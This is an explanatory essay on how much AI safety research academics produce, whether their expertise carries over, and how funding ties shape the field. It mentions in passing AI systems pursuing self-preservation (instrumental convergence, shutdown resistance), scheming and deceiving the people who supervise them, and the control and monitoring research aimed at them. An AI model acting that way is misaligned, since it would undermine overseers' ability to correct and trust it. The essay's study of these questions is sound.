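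A commenter named Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought the community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. If the community had 100 researchers, the academics would be equivalent to 43, which implies a 95% discount in the example. He thought that alignment probably requires focused attention and that people who are trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, but Buck considered two of the community's results from 2019 alone more significant than any of them. Leech replied that he had just happened across those nine.

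Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that nearly every cause gets indirect help from neighbouring fields, so Leech's finding would make AI safety a lower priority only if it got more such help than other causes. Another commenter observed that most academic AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety. A third pointed out that a large total amount of research can hide a gap. If a safe system has to be both robust and aligned, no amount of research on robustness alone is enough.

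Leech later said that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He said his model would be far more useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productive work on the real problem. Nobody has supplied such a measure, but several groups have since counted papers.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The broadest counts of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that annual output grew 315% over the period. The 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, still about 2% because AI research as a whole was also growing. In ETO's latest figures, published in *AI safety*, American organisations produced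 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the largest producers in the 2024 report, and only Google ranked ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in the 2025 update.

These numbers depend on a deliberately wide definition of safety research. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, it aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, explanations of a system's decisions, bias, testing, alignment with human values, and how people and machines work together. A paper on helping a driverless car recognise pedestrians in fog would count. The definition excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness means and most research on privacy. It also excludes research agendas, so a paper like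 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ordinarily wouldn't count, though many of the experiments it suggested would.

ETO's staff tested the definition by labelling articles themselves. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, then trained a model on that set to classify the rest. ETO describes the results as estimates and warns that people with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind.

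*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) used a much narrower definition, covering research motivated by the safety of "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers found 92 technical papers for 2019, 73 of them from organisations with an explicit safety focus. They found most papers by asking those organisations and reading the references in review articles, so they were likely to miss academics who worked alone.

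A machine learning researcher objected that the database's selection was unfair to junior doctoral students. Dan Hendrycks was first author of two papers on robustness in the same year. The database included the one with co-authors from DeepMind but left out the other, which had four times as many citations. The compilers added the missing paper but expected to drop it at the next review, because they thought someone would have done such work even if nobody cared about transformative AI. This test of additionality can exclude useful papers. The compilers said they would also drop most of DeepMind's similar papers.

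### Three leading conferences, 2019 to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers fewer places but shows the trend more clearly. The study, supported by a small grant from the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class included research on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, but not ordinary reliability work. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to it. It classified 2,328 papers as safety research, 4.2% of the total.

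| Conference year | Safety's share of accepted papers | Number of papers behind the share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Researchers wrote many of the 2024 papers in the year after ChatGPT's release.

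*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found almost the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This agreement is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models, nearly identical lists of subjects and many of the same papers. Silva and Oduro also repeated the classification on samples with a Google model, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper about 98% of the time. A human reader sided with the Google model in 18 of 30 disagreements, always because the DeepSeek model had kept a paper that did not belong. A second, stricter stage then removed many borderline papers.

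Changing the definition of safety research affects the count far more than changing the model that classifies the papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords. Their definition of safety included robustness, verification and explanation. The first stage of Silva and Oduro's classification covered 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. It classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and about 10% as ethics.

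### What the papers study

The 2,328 papers in the three-conference count fall mostly into a few subjects.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a network produces its answers | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
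| Safeguards | Block harmful requests or outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI whose work people can't fully check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch a running model for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 |
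| Model organisms | Build misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study AI's role in biological threats | 3 |

The remaining five subjects, including multi-agent safety and AI policy, account for 108 papers. The first four rows make up 73% of the total. Dangerous-capability tests, scheming, control and biorisk, the four subjects closest to the community's public warnings, make up 4.3%. In Silva and Oduro's count, which stops at 2025, the same four make up 1.3%, or 28 of 2,182 papers.

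Leech's commenter had worried about this gap, but conference proceedings exaggerate it because they leave out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. The figures are stronger evidence that academic venues publish little on these four subjects than that nobody studies them.

### Who writes them

The three-conference count also includes a full-text search for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, based on its own list. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The community's output therefore grew thirtyfold, while papers with no visible connection to it rose from 4 to 804.

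Nine papers are too few to establish where the decline began, but the later years also show a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers available in full had a tracked connection. Excluding 2026, the figure is about 450 of 1,330, or a third, which is twice the share in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the difference.

Whether a paper is tracked doesn't show whether it came from a university. The list includes Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, which led 46 papers. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48, and Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107. Papers from companies missing from the list would also count as untracked. Still, most AI papers involve academics. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026)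 identified the authors' employers for about 23,300 AI preprints from 2024 and found that 64% had only academic authors, 27% had both academic and industry authors, and 8% had only industry authors. Unless safety research is very different from other AI research, university researchers wrote or co-wrote most of the 804 papers.

Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund is next with 10, and the Future of Life Institute has 8. Open Philanthropy's influence may be wider, since a student it once supported may later write papers with other funding. The acknowledgements also don't show how many of the 120 papers would have been written without its support.

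### New research or a wider label

These counts could mean that academia has taken up AI safety, or that academics now use its vocabulary for work they would have done anyway. Hobbhahn saw researchers relabel their topics, and a model that reads only titles and abstracts depends on how authors describe their own work. Silva and Oduro tried to exclude papers that treated safety as a side issue. This removed 31% of the candidates, but the steep growth remained, so passing mentions don't explain it. However, two models showed only moderate agreement, corrected for chance, on which papers to drop, and an old project could still pass this filter if its author presented safety as the main goal.

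The papers' topics are better evidence that much of the work is new. Relabelling should mainly add papers on topics that existed long before anyone called them safety, such as adversarial robustness. That was the largest topic in the three-conference count from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's narrower count, the fastest-growing topics were attacks on language models, safeguards for them and methods of training them. Few academics could have worked on these topics before capable language models existed, and many of the papers must therefore reflect a real change in what researchers study.

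Concern about catastrophe may explain little of that change. Companies that sell chatbots also want them to follow instructions and resist misuse, and a doctoral student can test an attack on an open model and publish the result within months. In 2023 a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academia's part in the field would grow faster than any other. Commenters expected the newcomers to choose robustness, interpretability and the behaviour of current models, because those topics suit conferences. Both predictions have held up well. The figures suggest that universities have mainly taken up the parts of AI safety that they can study on existing language models and publish quickly.

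The counts for 2026 are incomplete because no comparable count of NeurIPS papers had appeared by 5 December, and the conference's workshops run from 11 to 13 December. If NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its 30,709 submissions and safety has the same share as at ICLR and ICML, it will add roughly 640 safety papers. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, including *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*, *Interpretability as a Science* and *Who Verifies the Agents?*, but we can't tell from the titles how many papers each workshop will attract.

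None of the counts measures importance. The three-conference count was meant to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but language models judged this poorly and even people sometimes contradicted one another. One commenter on the 2023 forecast guessed that most academic safety research would do nothing to prevent extinction but that 0.05% might prove critical. At that rate, the 804 untracked papers from 2026 would probably include no critical ones, while ETO's 45,000 articles would include about 22.

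## Whether academic expertise carries over to AI safety

Hundreds of conference papers on AI safety now come each year from researchers with no visible link to the AI safety community. Many people in that community doubt that newcomers from universities can judge what matters, because they think skill in an established field carries over to safety only partly and unpredictably. Their doubt combines several claims, which need different evidence:

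- Academics do not know the safety literature.
- Academic careers reward problems that lead quickly to papers, whether or not the answers would make advanced AI safer.
- Outstanding work in another field does not predict good work on safety.
- Nobody has properly tested anyone's judgment about safety, including that of safety researchers.

A professor could know the literature thoroughly and still choose problems because they are publishable. If nobody's judgment has passed a proper test, it is hard to show that a famous newcomer's judgment is worse than a veteran's.

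### What academics have read

The most direct evidence on what academics know comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by Severin Field, who was a fellow at ERA:AI, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 answers. The occupations Field reports match a group of 86 people, including 57 academics and eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI.

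Field asked how well people knew several ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

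| Idea | Academics who had at most heard of it | All respondents who had at most heard of it | All who knew a little | All who knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field does not report how many people knew a little, so that column shows the remainder. The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The other 63% combines people who knew only the name with people who had never come across it, so some of them had heard of it too.

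The sample of academics is so small that sampling error alone could put the true share who had at most heard of instrumental convergence between about 57% and 81%. Nine in ten of the people Field invited did not reply. If people interested in safety were more likely to answer, ignorance of the literature is more common than the table suggests.

But people can understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something like the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term.

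The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the literature. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The survey can't establish that learning about AI safety makes experts more worried, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who think the worry is silly. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms are presumably more likely to believe in astrology, but teaching astronomers those terms would not convert many of them.

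The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers in the survey could explain most of that correlation. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.3 for academics. If they also averaged 3.5 on the survey's 0-to-4 scale of familiarity with the term, and everyone else averaged 1.1 (both assumed figures), the differences between the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.2 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among academics.

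Field also tested whether reading changes minds by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but opinions moved only slightly towards concern, and chance could explain the change.

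Field thinks people hold coherent worldviews that a short text rarely changes. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could reliably detect only large effects. Participants also spent just five minutes on one excerpt, which is a poor substitute for knowing a literature.

An hour of discussion had more effect on a friendlier audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares, the president of MIRI, at Harvard that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

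This suggests that hearing the argument can cause concern, at least until the end of the evening, but the study had no comparison group and the speaker helped write it. The audience was also unusually worried. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey. Within this audience, people who knew the subject well started with much the same estimates as people who did not, so knowledge and concern were not linked, whereas they were in Field's survey.

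Knowing the literature also helps people to criticise it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and mathematical arguments that advanced AI would be hard to switch off support fears of catastrophe. It also finds that some proposed technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make a system much less useful.

Field's survey is good evidence that many AI academics don't know the safety literature, but it only weakly supports the claim that this explains their doubts. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, a reading list would mostly solve it.

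### What academic careers reward

Even academics with deep expertise have to publish. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a reader named Simon argued that this pushes them towards work they can do with current systems and subproblems they can solve quickly. He said they neglect the core difficulties, which may yield nothing publishable for years. He thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in ten.

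Two of the best-known alignment researchers, who disagree about much else, share a concern about how people in the field choose problems. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper". Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), listed 27 disagreements but agreed that people drift towards whatever research is most tractable. He pointed out that other fields often choose problems just within reach, whereas alignment researchers took up theirs because it was important, with no guarantee that it is soluble.

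Few conference papers concern the dangers that the community warns about most, which fits this account. But Yudkowsky was describing the whole AI safety field, including nonprofits funded by donations. Independent researchers also have to show funders results, so moving the work out of universities would not remove the temptation.

The original poster replied to Simon that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, which publishing forces people to do. The poster thought some distortion would be better than being unable to measure much progress at all. Another commenter doubted that anyone could simplify alignment without losing what mattered, and suspected that anyone who did might already have solved the hardest part.

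The two sides also argued over interpretability. Steven, the commenter who had objected to endowed chairs, said that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks. The post's author answered that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's decisions, came from universities. Both claims can be true, because SHAP and LIME address a different problem. They estimate which features of an input affected the output, and can do this without looking inside the network. Academics did very well on the part of the problem that was easier to specify, roughly as Simon's argument predicts.

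*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers who study the effects of AI on people, and interviewed 17. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and human-level AI, was slipping other work into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee described a colleague who wanted to give up large studies of people and go back to benchmarks, which give good results within months. Interviewees also described a large difference in cost, with one putting a computational paper at under $1,000 and another having planned an experiment on people that would have cost $300,000.

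However, when Bo and colleagues asked all the respondents what stopped them from studying people, career pressure ranked near the bottom. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated the effect on their careers 0.9 and the effect on publication 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of money. Lack of time may partly reflect career pressure. The survey also missed people who had left the field or never entered it because it would not lead to a job.

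Incentives affect what academics work on much more than what they can judge. A professor who writes papers about blurred photographs because conferences accept them may still give a sound opinion of someone else's research plan. A funder can also change the incentives by paying for harder problems. Leech's 80% discount was meant to account for the loss from letting academics choose their own topics.

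### Hiring celebrated outsiders

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that eminent scientists' talent would not carry over to alignment, so a funder could not "just pay $5 million apiece" for them to change fields and expect great alignment work.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why talent in other fields may not carry over to alignment. Mathematicians and physicists usually learn fairly quickly whether an idea works, and other people can see who is good at the work. Someone who thrives on such feedback may do much worse without it. Celebrated scientists also chose fields in which their talent would be easy to recognise, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. Yudkowsky also thought the ability that alignment requires was rare, and he admitted that he could not train it in others. Newcomers would probably not know where the real difficulties were, and their funders could not tell good work from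 bad without his help. His test for a core alignment researcher was whether they could have written his list unprompted.

He conceded that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance than a random person. He preferred to promise large rewards for good work once it was done and, separately, to pay people in advance if they seemed likely to produce it. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined worlds that survive advanced AI, in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thought talent for physics could be useful, but doubted that money could redirect it late in a career.

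In his reply, Christiano challenged the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's argument, though he did not discuss hiring. He thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before any system became dangerous. They could build small models of alignment failures, try to meet interpretability standards that nobody yet meets, and work on open theoretical questions. If he is right, alignment is more like other sciences than Yudkowsky allowed, and scientific skill should carry over better. Christiano agreed, however, that commercial pressure would not force anyone to solve alignment in time, and that some of the largest questions would depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

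Christiano also disputed Yudkowsky's authority to say how research works. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and had expected advanced AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. Christiano thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve, so he considered its failure to solve alignment weak evidence about what others could do.

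Christiano said it was simply wrong to test researchers by whether they could have written Yudkowsky's list unprompted. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no reason to prioritise. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He said the report described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which were not on the list. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment commented that no other field worked this way, and that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently before helping to stop it.

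Part of the dispute can be resolved by separating how well eminence predicts success from how much eminent scientists cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 celebrated scientists would make an important contribution to alignment if a funder hired them, compared with one in 500 promising doctoral students. Eminence would then be an excellent predictor. But at $5 million per scientist and $150,000 per student, the funder would spend $250 million for each scientist who contributed and $75 million for each student who did. Yudkowsky could therefore be right to doubt the $5 million hires and wrong to think that eminence is weak evidence of ability.

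Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have since moved into safety, though their track record there is limited. Christiano earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science before his work on training AI. His case clearly shows that skills from another field can carry over, but he moved early and out of interest, so he also fits Yudkowsky's concession.

Scott Aaronson's case is a better test, because he was already a leading complexity theorist, an expert on how much computation problems require, when he joined OpenAI to work on safety in 2022. He devised a way to hide a statistical watermark in a language model's text so that a detector can recognise it. The method is elegant and could help catch cheating and propaganda, but it doesn't address the danger Yudkowsky was writing about, an AI system that turns against people. This fits the idea that eminent newcomers find safety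 problems that suit their existing skills, though one person's project can't settle the question.

Most of the other moves, such as those of Tsimerman and the string theorist Eva Silverstein, date from 2026 and are too recent to assess. These scientists chose to enter the field, some because they had become worried about AI, so even many successes among them would be weak evidence about scientists attracted only by money. A fairer test would be to give comparable grants to eminent newcomers and promising unknown researchers, then have independent judges assess the work years later without knowing who did it.

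### Testing judgment without an answer key

When Yudkowsky complains that newcomers "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work", he assumes that somebody can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is one of the few published attempts to measure whether anyone can. The researchers wanted to know whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, and first had to find out how far human experts agreed.

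Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for the study, in groups of three that addressed the same question. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues limited the count to revised judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident.

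The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, with no proposal appearing more than ten times. For the 85 pairs that could be checked, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which one other person had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

The 77% figure covers only the clearest cases, after discussion, among people from two neighbouring organisations. Agreement among safety researchers in general was little better than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for each batch of 15. A funder deciding on a large grant would take much longer, and might agree with colleagues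 more often.

In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and reading could resolve these. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. If specialists disagree mainly for these last two reasons, teaching academics the literature would let them join the discussion but would not settle it.

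As with the NeurIPS experiments, agreement does not show that the judgments are right, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. Baig and colleagues also did not ask any outside academics to rate the proposals. If machine learning professors had matched the labels as often as safety researchers did, that would have been good evidence that expertise carries over. A score of 50% would have shown that safety researchers share a distinct set of judgments, but not that those judgments are correct.

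The AI models' results loosely parallel Yudkowsky's claim about geniuses. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance, though several of these models were among the best in the world at tasks with clear answers, such as programming. But models fail in peculiar ways. These gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, so their scores are a poor guide to how a professor would do.

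Another approach is to ask experts to judge arguments instead of conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects where nobody can look up the answer. They scored each critique on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central a point it attacked. In one example about a voting system, four raters gave a critique overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. They could agree closely on how much the critique weakened the position without agreeing on the best way to vote. But one person supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the raters sometimes discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Much of the evidence about expert judgment here depends on a handful of people. Navaie's survey of alignment papers also relied on a single reader,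 although the full plan called for two.

Polls of AI researchers can reach many people, but they still show only how common an opinion is, not how well anyone has checked it. The 2023 survey that produced the median of 5% had 2,778 respondents. Tom Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 open letter, declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions asked respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, and that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers with fewer emails to answer. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reasonably replied that it was worth knowing whether the field as a whole was worried.

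Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because we eventually see whether they were right. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. In Field's survey, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods could produce human-level AI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers agreed much more than academics, averaging 3.6 out of 5 against 2.4. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, which favours the safety researchers' view. But their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. Someone who foresaw rapid progress could still be wrong about whether the resulting systems would turn on their makers.

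### Safety researchers' own blind spots

Academics make similar complaints about safety researchers. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew slightly less than the other groups about standard machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, which model dependencies among uncertain quantities. This is weak evidence, because the survey included few safety researchers and most came from one fellowship. Among academics, 44% had at most heard of Markov random fields. Still, the survey result fits Hobbhahn's impression that the safety community sometimes reinvents existing work, as one would expect of people who mainly read one another's.

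Bo and colleagues interviewed a technical researcher who suspected some prejudice within the AI safety community, whose members think that much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia. That view is partly true of new methods for studying language models, but it is a bad reason to ignore academic knowledge about people.

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who dealt mainly with behavioural and biological scientists, wrote that many of them became excited when they heard that AI should share human values, since they studied human values. The scientists asked whether safety researchers would respect their expertise and want to work with them. The commenter had to answer "Probably not", because they would need technical knowledge of machine learning. A staff member of an interdisciplinary fellowship replied that the fellowship existed to recruit people like them.

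Bo and colleagues' results are consistent with this complaint but milder. They asked respondents how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, from people losing skills to human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, preferred the methods that involved people. Technical researchers had a weaker preference and collaborated across disciplines least often. For a distant but severe risk such as extinction, Bo and colleagues estimate from a fitted model that sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people about 0.4 points higher than the other methods, while technical researchers rated them only about 0.1 points higher.

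Technical and sociotechnical researchers disagree about the value of studying people, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which group is mistaken. Technical researchers may undervalue such studies, or sociotechnical researchers may overvalue the methods they were trained in. Some of the interviewees who wanted more human evidence also criticised existing experiments as badly designed. The participants were probably more sympathetic to research on people than most, since interviewees who volunteered for a follow-up tended to be interested in it already.

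The best argument for including social scientists is a case in which engineers were wrong about how people would use their tools. Researchers in explainable AI built tools that show users the reasons for a model's decision, assuming this would help people use AI well. Bo and colleagues recount that when others tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely on the AI too much and make worse decisions. A benchmark of explanation quality alone would not have revealed this. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, so they too could fail if that person relies on the AI too much.

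Economists have had a better reception lately. The Alignment Project gave a grant to Bergemann and Morris, for example, and an interviewee who reviews grants told Bo and colleagues that funders were becoming more open to research on AI's social side.

### Which questions a given academic can judge

A single claim about AI risk often contains questions from several subjects, and few experts are competent in all of them.

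| Question | Who is well placed to judge it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Does an experiment on an existing model show what its authors claim? | Machine learning researchers | Whether the result will hold for a much more capable system |
| Is a theorem about AI agents true? | Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists | Whether its assumptions fit real systems |
| Does an argument for catastrophe follow from its premises? | Philosophers, and others with practice in criticising arguments | Whether the premises about future AI are true |
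| Will people notice and correct an AI system's mistakes? | Psychologists and researchers who study how people use computers | Whether people could still do so if the system set out to deceive them |
| Will competing companies pay for safety measures? | Economists and political scientists | Whether the measures would work |
| Which safety project is most worth funding? | Safety researchers, in clear cases, if agreement with one another is a guide | Whether the project they prefer would achieve more |
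| How likely is a catastrophe in the next ten years? | Nobody with a tested record | |

Open Philanthropy divided its 2016 review of MIRI along similar lines, with outside professors mainly assessing progress and its own advisers assessing relevance. The professors' verdict was the stronger evidence, because they assess papers for a living and their colleagues often correct them. The advisers had thought harder about relevance, which was the more important question, but no result had ever shown whether they judged it well.

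Some academics have the expertise described in more than one row of the table. A machine learning professor who has spent years reading the safety literature can judge both an experiment and its relevance better than a colleague who is new to the subject. It is therefore useful to ask academics what they have read on safety, even though Field's survey does not show that reading more would make anyone more worried. Seniority is a less useful guide, because the extra years help professors learn from their mistakes only on questions that their field could answer.

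A minister who hears an eminent computer scientist call AI takeover implausible should ask which step of the argument fails. If the scientist says that networks of this kind cannot learn to plan ahead, that is a claim about machine learning, and the scientist's opinion deserves considerable weight. But if the objection is that somebody would simply switch the system off, as 35% of Field's respondents believed, it depends partly on how companies and governments behave under pressure, which the minister may know more about.

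## Funding ties, insularity and independence

Critics say the AI safety community has partly vouched for itself, because a few like-minded donors pay for its nonprofits, its research training programmes and some of the professors who lend it credibility. They argue that ministers and other outsiders may therefore think several independent experts agree when those experts have the same funder. Donors could create this apparent agreement by changing what researchers say, or merely by choosing researchers who already agree with them.

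### Who pays whom

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor. According to Transformer, it gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. A small group of donors with similar views also funds much of the training that brings people into the field, including MATS.

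The ties are personal as well as financial. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. When Transformer described these links, Christiano was working on AI safety for the US government and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article's sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

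In the two best-documented cases of eminent supporters, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, the opinion came before the money.

Even if funding changes no one's mind, it can mislead outsiders about how common a view is among professors. Suppose 20 professors in a hypothetical group of 100 worry about AI takeover, and a donor funds 15 of them but only one of the other 80. A journalist who interviews the 16 funded professors will find that 94% are worried, compared with 20% of the whole group. The funded professors will also have more students, events and time to talk to journalists.

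Funding is much less concentrated among academics generally. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of only about 5% of the safety papers at three leading conferences, so the charge applies mainly to the community's organisations and the academics closest to them.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that effective altruists, people concerned with existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one community with its own epistemic culture, a shared set of habits for deciding what counts as knowledge and whom to believe. According to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, they were also studying the daily work of alignment researchers.

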